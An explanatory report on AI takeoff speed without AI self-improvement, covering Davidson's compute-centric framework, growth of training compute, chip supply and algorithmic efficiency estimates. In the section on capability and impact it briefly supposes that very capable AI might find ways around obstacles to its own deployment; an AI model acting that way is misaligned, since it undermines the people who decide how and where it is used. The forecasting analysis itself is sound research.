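# AI takeoff speed when effective compute grows only through human investment

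## What is takeoff speed, and why calculate it without AI automation?

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence goes from doing a modest part of human mental work to being able to do all of it. It matters to forecasters because it determines how long governments, companies and researchers have to react between the first very large economic effects of AI and systems that could replace human thinking altogether. Many estimates include a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up progress by helping to build better AI systems. Forecasters can also calculate a human-investment baseline, which leaves out that loop and assumes that only people advance the technology, by paying for larger training runs and doing research on chips and algorithms.

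The word "takeoff" has had several meanings. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for the period between human-level AI and AI far beyond human ability. In the research group AI Impacts' summary of his scheme, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

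Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder then called Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff over an earlier stretch of development. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. Fewer years means a faster takeoff. Davidson starts below human level because AI could already have enormous effects there, and he thinks disagreements about takeoff depend more on this stretch than on what follows it.

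In this definition, a cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does, so a plumber's work includes cognitive tasks as well as physical ones. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from doing the engineering and reorganising needed for AI to take over the task, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. A task that AI could take over only after a five-year reorganisation of the firm does not count. "Automate" means that AI can perform the task and that there is enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it would take to replace everyone who does it. Davidson found that computing power is rarely the limiting factor, and the simpler versions of the calculation ignore it.

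Davidson admits that the 20% starting threshold is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as automated driving could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of that paid for human labour, so automating 20% of the labour would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. It is harder to tell when AI has reached the threshold. No statistical office counts the share of tasks that AI could readily do, and the tasks in the economy change as people invent new ones. In 2023 Davidson had to infer from estimates of the AI market, then $10–100 billion a year, that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

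### Capability and impact

Both milestones are defined by what AI *could* do, so they concern capabilities takeoff, which is how fast AI systems improve. Davidson's shorter companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, distinguishes this from impact takeoff, which is how fast the systems' effect on some part of the world grows.

Capability and impact can grow at very different speeds. Davidson guessed in that post that, with AI automation included, capabilities would take about three years to go from 20% to 100%, but deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, assuming that the AI does what its developers intend. New technologies usually take decades to show up in economic growth. Workers and firms that stand to lose will resist, and people will be slow to hand important decisions to machines even when good evidence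 shows the machines are safe. Davidson was not confident that impact would grow more slowly than capability, though. Companies might hold back their systems until they had something superhuman and then release it all at once, or very capable AI might find ways around the obstacles to its own use. In either case, impact would arrive late and then grow faster than capability had.

Economic growth is easy to measure, but Davidson did not use it as the main yardstick because capabilities could explode while output barely moved. The human-investment baseline is a calculation about capabilities, so weak productivity figures are not direct evidence against it. It also does not predict when AI will have replaced any particular group of workers.

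### Effective compute and how its growth adds up

To calculate how long it will take until AI can do everything, Davidson tracks AI progress with a single quantity called effective compute. This is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency is included because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. Davidson sets the efficiency of 2020 algorithms to one. If algorithms in 2025 get as much from one operation as 2020 algorithms got from ten, each operation in 2025 counts as ten.

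Training compute in turn depends on how much a developer spends and on how many operations a dollar buys, which is the price-performance of the hardware. For the largest training run in the world at a given time, this gives:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × price-performance × dollars spent on the run

Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add:

growth of effective compute = growth of algorithmic efficiency + growth of price-performance + growth of spending

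In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $100 million on a training run, and each dollar buys 10^18 operations, so the training compute is 10^26 FLOP. The algorithms are ten times as efficient as those of 2020, so the effective compute is 10^27 FLOP. Over the next year, the algorithms become twice as efficient, and price-performance and the developer's spending each increase by a factor of 1.25. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 2 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 3.1.

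Forecasters usually express such growth in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so the number of OOMs is the base-10 logarithm of the growth factor. In the example, the algorithms contribute 0.30 OOM a year and the other two terms about 0.10 each, for a total of about 0.5 OOM a year, which is the same pace as 3.1 times a year. The doubling time is 0.30 (the logarithm of 2) divided by the OOMs per year. Here that is 0.30 / 0.5 = 0.6 years, or a little over seven months.

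Adding ordinary percentage growth rates gives the wrong total. The three terms in the example grew by 100%, 25% and 25%, which sums to 150%, but effective compute grew by more than 210%. Addition is exact only for logarithms, or for what Davidson calls instantaneous growth rates, the *g* in the exponential formula e^(gt). A quantity that doubles about every three years has an instantaneous rate of about 22% a year. Dividing an instantaneous rate by 2.3 converts it to OOMs, in this case just under 0.1 a year.

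The length of takeoff in years is the effective FLOP gap, in OOMs, divided by the number of OOMs that effective compute grows each year. The gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is four OOMs, with a very wide range. If effective compute grew by half an OOM a year, developers would cross that gap in eight years.

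All of this rests on the strong assumption that some amount of compute would have been enough to train fully capable AI with the ideas of 2020, and that every later improvement in algorithms only reduces the amount needed. If full automation needs a quite different idea, more effective compute will not produce it on the predicted schedule. Davidson's framework also has no separate term for training data or for the practice environments in which models learn tasks, and either could be the bottleneck.

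### What the baseline leaves out, and what it keeps

AI can raise effective compute by several routes. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three feedback loops inside AI development, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, includes a wider one that runs through the whole economy. The baseline sets all of them to zero:

- AI systems doing research on algorithms, including writing the code and running the experiments.
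- AI systems doing research on chip technology.
- AI systems raising the output of the factories that produce chips.
- AI systems making the economy as a whole grow faster, which would leave more money for training runs.

In Davidson's full simulation, spending on the largest training run rises with world output, so if AI raised economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending would grow four percentage points faster too. The baseline excludes this effect and keeps economic growth at about 3% a year.

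In the baseline without AI automation, better AI still speeds up progress, but only by leading people to invest more because they expect AI to be valuable. Companies spend more on training and devote a larger share of the world's chips to a single run. Chip designers and algorithm researchers get bigger budgets and hire more colleagues. Davidson expects such investment to jump once people "wake up" to the economic and strategic potential of AI, either because impressive demonstrations draw in outside money or because AI companies reinvest what they earn. He does not model these motives in detail, but estimates how fast total investment would grow.

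Davidson says the baseline shows how fast takeoff would be if nobody deployed the AIs in the real world and "just used them for demos". This description is helpful but a little too strict, since a company has no AI revenue to reinvest unless customers use its products. A more exact reading is that money from AI sales can pay for human researchers and computer chips, but the work AI does for customers adds nothing to economic growth or the pace of research.

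The meaning of "without AI automation" is also a little vague. Engineers have used software to design chips and write programs for decades, and nobody wants to exclude all of that, so forecasters have to pick a cut-off. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario project, defines progress without AI as progress in which no AI system from after 2024 speeds up work on algorithms. A different cut-off year would give a somewhat different baseline.

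### Uses of a calculation with the loop switched off

Measuring how much AI is speeding up its own development requires a baseline without AI's help. Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long people alone would need to get from one level of AI to the next, and then apply a multiplier for the help that AI gives. For the step from an AI that matches the best human coder to one that matches the best human AI researcher, they put the human-only time at about four years, with a 15% chance that the first such coder already qualifies as the researcher. With AI doing much of the work, the median falls to 0.3 years. (Their baseline is narrower than Davidson's, since they hold both training compute and the number of researchers fixed.) Companies have begun to write similar comparisons into their safety rules. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's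 Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

The baseline also serves as a forecast for a world in which automated research disappoints or governments restrict it. Automation could plausibly disappoint, because even if AI takes over most of the steps in a research project, the steps it cannot do will limit the pace, and so may the wait for experiments to finish on a limited stock of chips. But the baseline probably overestimates growth in effective compute in such a world, because it assumes that investment continues and large training runs remain unrestricted. Investors who had seen automation fail might cut their spending, and a government worried enough to forbid AI from doing AI research might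 also limit large training runs.

Davidson's figures suggest that takeoff could be fast without AI automation, although people often assume that progress could become very rapid only once AI improved itself. If the effective FLOP gap were two OOMs instead of four, human investment alone would be enough to cross it in two to three years, because developers could close much of the gap by putting a larger share of existing chips into one training run. That share cannot rise indefinitely, so a wide gap takes disproportionately longer to cross. Someone who expects a fast takeoff without automation therefore has to believe either that the gap is narrow or that investment will grow much faster than Davidson supposed.

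In 2023 the baseline roughly described how AI progress happened, but by late 2026 it is a counterfactual. The evaluation organisation METR examined one leading developer from the inside for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra, who is a colleague of the investigators but did not work on the assessment, summarises its finding as a doubling of the pace of progress within a year, sustained mostly by AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share of the speed-up below half. Even on that estimate AI's contribution is well above zero, so the human-only rate can no longer be measured directly from current data. Forecasters have to extrapolate it from the years before AI contributed much, or subtract an estimate of AI's contribution from the observed rate.

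## How fast has training compute grown, and what drove it?

The training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to headline estimates in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). That is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling about every 5.2 months. Training compute combines spending and price-performance, two of the three terms in Davidson's equation, and most of the growth came from spending.

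### The trend depends on which models count

Epoch AI estimates growth by taking the models that were among the largest when they came out, plotting the logarithm of their training compute against release date, and fitting a straight line. A straight line on this plot means steady exponential growth, and its slope is the growth rate. For language models since 2020, Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is growth by a factor of four to six a year, or 0.6 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year.

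Growth before 2020 could be slower or faster than this, depending on the models in the sample. In 2024 Epoch AI went through the record back to 2010 and found these rates:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2× | 2.7–3.8× | 0.51 |
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× | 0.61 |
| Ten largest at release, all fields | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9× | 5.9–8.0× | 0.84 |
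| Ten largest at release, all fields | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× | 0.62 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× | 0.98 |
| Ten largest language models at release | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× | 0.70 |

A model counts as notable if it was highly cited, set a record on a benchmark, had historical importance or attracted many users. Notable models include many small academic ones, and their training compute grew slowly before 2020. Among the largest models, growth was faster in the early years and slowed around 2018. Epoch AI suggests that researchers in the early 2010s were using much less compute than they could have obtained, so they could scale up quickly once they saw that bigger models worked. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, and the slowdown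 itself is sensitive to a few data points. The post-2018 figure in the table leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their compute for simulated games. Including them lowers that figure to 3.3 times a year.

The 9.5× growth for language models is a poor guide to the future because they started much smaller than the largest AI systems in other fields and caught up around the time of GPT-3, in mid-2020. After that, they could grow only as fast as the frontier.

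Epoch AI recommended four to five times a year as the best summary of growth in training compute, and checked that range against models already released. Extrapolating from GPT-3 to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, gives a largest model of 1 × 10^25 FLOP at four times a year and 3 × 10^25 at five. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25. The two rates differ by only 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, but that compounds to a factor of about ten over a decade.

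### Estimating compute that companies do not disclose

AI companies often keep their training compute secret, so many of the data points are estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, describes three ways to make them.

The preferred method is to count the operations. For a language model the usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. If developers train on the same data several times, each pass counts. If a model uses only some of its parameters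 for each token, only those count.

If the size of the model or its data is unknown, researchers can work from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is typically 30–50% for large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. OpenAI disclosed that training its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. At a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

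When a company discloses neither, researchers can estimate a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that Claude 3 Opus was trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The method assumes that the developer's algorithms were about as efficient as everyone else's. Using such estimates to study how performance depends on compute would be circular, and Epoch AI says analysts should exclude them from that work.

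Epoch AI's 90% intervals for training compute extend a factor of 3 in either direction for estimates it rates "confident", 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. Epoch rates its GPT-4 estimate "speculative" because it depends on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

A growth rate is less uncertain than the individual compute estimates behind it. If every estimate were three times too high, the growth rate would not change, and random errors partly cancel across dozens of models. A rate calculated from only two models is much less reliable. If the models are six years apart, a tenfold error in one estimate changes the annual growth rate by a factor of almost 1.5. The evidence is also weakest for the most recent part of the trend, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier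 models after early 2025 is limited.

Epoch AI counts all operations equally, whether they handle 32-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones. Chips can do more operations per second at lower precision, so part of the measured growth may come from developers switching to less precise numbers.

### Spending grew faster than price-performance

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and the price-performance of AI chips by a factor of 1.49. Together, these imply that training compute grows by a factor of 5.2 a year, which is close to the measured rate. Spending contributes 0.54 OOMs a year and price-performance 0.17, so spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth.

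The close match is partly luck, because the figures cover different periods. The price-performance estimate covers only 2023 to 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of the AI chips sold by their total cost in constant 2025 dollars. The 90% interval is 36% to 66% growth a year. Price-performance rose at only 6% a year until mid-2024, so a forecaster measuring it early that year would have seen little improvement. It then grew at roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

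Over longer periods, hardware cost-effectiveness has improved at a similar or slightly lower average rate. Nvidia's GB300, which started selling in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, an improvement of about 1.5 times a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI used a long-run rate of 1.35 times a year. Combined with the 3.5× annual growth in costs, that rate still means training compute grows 4.7 times a year.

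Estimates of spending growth disagree more. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The paper spread the price of the hardware over its useful life and charged each model for the part it used. Combined with price-performance growth of 1.35 times a year, this rate would make training compute grow only 3.2 times a year, less than Epoch AI measured at the frontier after 2018. Cheaper low-precision arithmetic, better utilisation and differences in the models sampled could each explain some of the gap. If both cost estimates are right for the periods they cover, spending growth has sped up.

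Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million. The training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

The same growth can be broken down by what developers did with their hardware. Epoch AI looked at the ten largest models at each point since 2018 and fitted a separate trend to each component:

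- The number of chips per run grew 1.69 times a year.
- The length of the run grew 1.53 times a year.
- The speed of each chip grew 1.41 times a year.

Multiplying the growth rates for number of chips, length of training runs and chip speed gives 3.6 times a year, somewhat below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly for these models. The gap arises because some models lack data for some components. Among models with data on all three, the combined growth was 4.3 times a year. In logarithmic terms, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Utilisation may also have improved by about 1.1 times a year, but only 22 of the models had figures for it.

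Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the length of the training run in hours, grew about 2.6 times a year. That is close to the growth in costs of 2.4 times a year that Cottier and colleagues found, as one would expect if the cost of a chip-hour changed little. Developers were mostly paying for more chip-hours, and each new generation of chips did more work per hour for only a little more money.

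Unlike the other two components, longer training runs need no additional hardware. A company that trains for six months instead of three doubles its training compute with the chips it already has. In its more recent data on language models since 2020, Epoch AI found that run length grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. This cannot continue for long, since runs of more than about nine months are uneconomical. Developers would then need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

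### Training runs have outgrown the supply of chips

Training compute has been growing faster than the world's computing capacity. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Since 2024 it has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, or 0.40 OOM. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, shows up in its sales.

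Sales add to a stock of chips already running. Epoch AI estimates that the stock's computing power, measured in H100s, tripled in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth will approach the same rate, because most of the computing power at any time is in recently sold chips. Epoch AI also found that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips had grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019.

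The largest run can grow five times a year on a supply that grows more slowly because it is only a small part of the total:

compute of the largest run = the world's AI computing over a year × the run's share of it

If the largest run's training compute grows fivefold a year and the world's computing grows threefold, the run's share of that computing has to grow by two thirds every year. If the world's computing grows 2.5-fold a year, the share has to double every year. Developers can raise the share by using more of the world's chips at once or by using them for more of the year. Once the share stops rising, the largest run can grow only as fast as the world's computing, which at recent rates means 0.4 to 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year instead of 0.7.

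A single training run still uses a very small share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's estimates of the chip stock imply that about 10 million H100-equivalents were running on average in 2025. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so at 40% utilisation all these chips could have done about 1.3 × 10^29 operations that year. Grok 4 used around 0.4% of that. No developer can get anywhere near all of this compute, because many companies own the chips and use most of them to serve customers or run experiments.

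Individual companies' computing power has grown faster than the total supply. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the computing power available to OpenAI roughly quadruples each year, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. These figures are more reliable than most because they come from OpenAI's disclosures of its electrical capacity. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. If developers used the entire largest site for a single training run and made runs 1.4 times longer each year, training compute would grow about 4.6 times a year.

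### Are the newest models on the trend?

In September 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025. Earlier record-setting runs in Epoch AI's list of models include GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25, Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0 × 10^25, GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10^26 and Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10^26. Training compute grew an average of 4.2 times a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4 and 3.9 times a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, both a little below the headline rate. Starting at GPT-3 lowers the first figure, because GPT-3 was about three times as large as any earlier language model, and any rate calculated from two models depends heavily on which two are chosen. Still, growth across the record-setting runs is closer to four times a year than five.

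Training compute has grown less for the best models than for the largest ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT generations had each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the last. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern.

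Epoch AI thinks the training run was smaller because OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining) and then refine it (post-training). Until 2024, post-training usually took about a hundredth as much compute as pretraining. New methods for training models to reason made post-training much more productive, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI could get better results sooner by applying these methods to a smaller model. Davidson's framework counts such a saving as algorithmic efficiency, so the smaller training run does not mean that effective compute had stopped growing.

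The saving was also temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of total training compute, and developers would then have to scale up the whole run again. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

Evidence on the training compute of 2026 models is mostly indirect. Outside guesses for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, are around 10^27 FLOP. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A quarter of them running for three months at 40% utilisation could do about 10^27 operations at 16-bit precision, or twice as many at 8-bit. The quarter and the three months are assumptions, so the true figure could easily be several times higher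 or lower.

If the largest training run has grown fourfold a year since GPT-3, it should be 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP in April 2026. At fivefold a year, it should be 3.9 × 10^27. The guesses for Mythos fit the slower rate but are too rough to rule out the faster one. They do count against an exceptional leap in training compute by Anthropic, because a run of 10^27 FLOP is no larger than the older trend predicts.

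The available hardware indicates only how large GPT-6's training run could have been. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at growth of four to five times a year gives about 3.5 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. A run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would take about 1.3 million H100-equivalents for three months, or half as many for six months. The larger number is three quarters of all the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, so it could probably have managed a run of that size if it was willing to take the chips away from experiments and customers. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had reached 1.5 million H100-equivalents by November and could do such a run by itself. Money was not obviously the constraint either. At the 2025 cost trend, a run on this scale would cost about $3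 billion, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

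## How fast do training algorithms improve?

Between 2012 and 2023, the training compute needed to reach a given level of language modelling performance fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, according to the standard estimate. That is 0.43 orders of magnitude a year, compared with about 0.7 from growth in training compute. Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than compute because researchers can't observe it directly. They estimate how much AI models should have improved from extra compute alone and credit the rest to algorithms. Recent experiments suggest that some of the improvement credited to algorithms also came from larger training runs.

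### Fitting a scaling law with a term for time

The simplest way to measure efficiency is to pick a benchmark score and track the least compute needed to reach it each year. The measured rate of improvement depends heavily on the score chosen. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every three weeks for 88%. The trend is also very noisy, because few models land near any one score.

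Erdil and Besiroglu proposed using all the models at once. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and training data, and added a term for time. For language models, the error is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. With compute as the only input, the formula looks like this:

reducible loss = B × C^(−β) × e^(−γt)

Here C is training compute, t is the date in years and B is a constant. The exponent β determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows, and γ determines how fast it falls each year at constant compute. The reducible loss excludes the part that no model could avoid, because text is never fully predictable. A developer can match last year's loss with last year's compute divided by e^(γ/β), so that factor is the annual gain in efficiency. If γ and β are equal, efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7 each year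 and doubles about every eight months.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a fuller version of the formula, with separate terms for model size and data, to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The models had published results on WikiText or Penn Treebank, two long-established text benchmarks. They tried about 90 variants of the formula and compared how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. In their preferred variant, efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to growth of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year, or 0.25 to 0.80 OOM a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on a 2024 estimate of 2 to 6 times a year.

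The trend, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, implies that training algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient, while physical compute grew roughly a millionfold. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain that large between any two models in their data, and they warned that some innovations might help only at certain scales. Their estimate covers only pretraining, and it cannot separate better algorithms from better data.

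A more damaging objection is that the formula assumes all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date, which can bias the fitted exponent β. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that companies choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If companies with better algorithms tend to use less data, data looks less useful than it is and the fitted β is too low. Because β is in the denominator, the estimated rate of progress is then too high. If companies with better algorithms tend to use more data, the bias runs the other way.

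Experiments that hold algorithms fixed put the exponent for data at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Taken at face value, the gap implies that the fit overstates the rate of progress ninefold, and that the true figure would be about 0.05 OOM a year, or 12%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho, who led the original work, conceded in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the argument was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

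A rate as low as 12% a year is hard to reconcile with the performance of individual models, though. At that rate, five years of progress would be worth less than a doubling of compute. Yet OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, scores far higher than GPT-3, from 2020, on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, after using about the same amount of training compute. Epoch AI estimates from this comparison that efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 per year.

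### Newer models give higher estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures progress with benchmark scores, which are closer than loss to what models can do. It combines scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To isolate the effect of compute, it compares models within three generations of Meta's Llama, each trained at several sizes with one recipe. Within a generation, models gained an average of 0.168 points for every 2.7-fold increase in compute. Frontier models gained another 0.297 points a year that extra compute did not explain. This implies that efficiency improves about 6-fold a year, or e^(0.297/0.168).

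The estimated rate of improvement ranges from 1 to 50 times a year, and most of this uncertainty comes from the 0.168 figure. The estimates are 5 and 4 times a year for the first two Llama generations but 20 for Llama 3.1, and Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain the difference.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency, including post-training, improved 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. This differs from progress at the frontier, and *GATE* warns that algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than they make new ones possible. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, is an example. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with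 3% of the training compute, but the teacher had to be trained first. The catch-up rate is too high for the human-investment baseline, which concerns developers at the frontier, who have no better model to copy.

Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates, and its best guess is that algorithms improve tenfold a year across all of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The higher figures take recent gains in post-training into account, but developers have published too little about their post-training compute to establish a trend.

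### Some gains appear only in large training runs

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At a tenfold improvement each year, DeepSeek-V3's training would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, but the two designs do not look different enough to account for that. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the unexplained gains by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade.

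The experiments started from a small Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and changed one component at a time. Better optimisers, activation functions, normalisation and ways of encoding word order each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes combined, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. The product of the individual savings is 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding estimates from other research for better datasets, better tokenisers (which split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token) brought the total to 76. The 22,000 figure is still about 290 times larger.

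The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes, none larger than 29 million parameters. The Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, with an exponent of 0.093 against the LSTM's 0.067. The Transformer therefore needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in compute more than doubles the Transformer's advantage. Removing the improvements made to Transformers since 2017 hardly changed the exponent, so those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

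The other gain that grew with scale came from dividing compute better between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes a larger share of the compute in larger runs.

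Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate these curves to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical compute budget for notable models in 2023, and account for a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. The move to Transformers contributes a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with only 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period could be as little as 20 times, or 1.3 times a year.

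The largest LSTM runs used under 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude to reach the 2023 budget. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Over eleven years, that range is equivalent to 1.8 to 2.6 times a year, so the annual rate is less sensitive than the total. Researchers have also tuned large Transformers far more than large LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might scale better. The study ends in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models.

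If an algorithm's efficiency gains grow with scale, its measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm it is compared with. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with more compute each time. Compared with an LSTM, its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, it stays twice as efficient, so its growth rate is zero. The 63% growth comes entirely from adding compute, since the algorithm never changes.

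### Better data or better models?

Much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress may be better training data. Beren Millidge argued this, mainly from experience, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested it by training small models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the latest drew on the whole web, with a trained classifier selecting useful text.

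Patel and Han compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because loss depends on which text a model trained on. At 10^19 FLOP of training compute, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for the same scores by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined factor of 44, or 1.9 per year.

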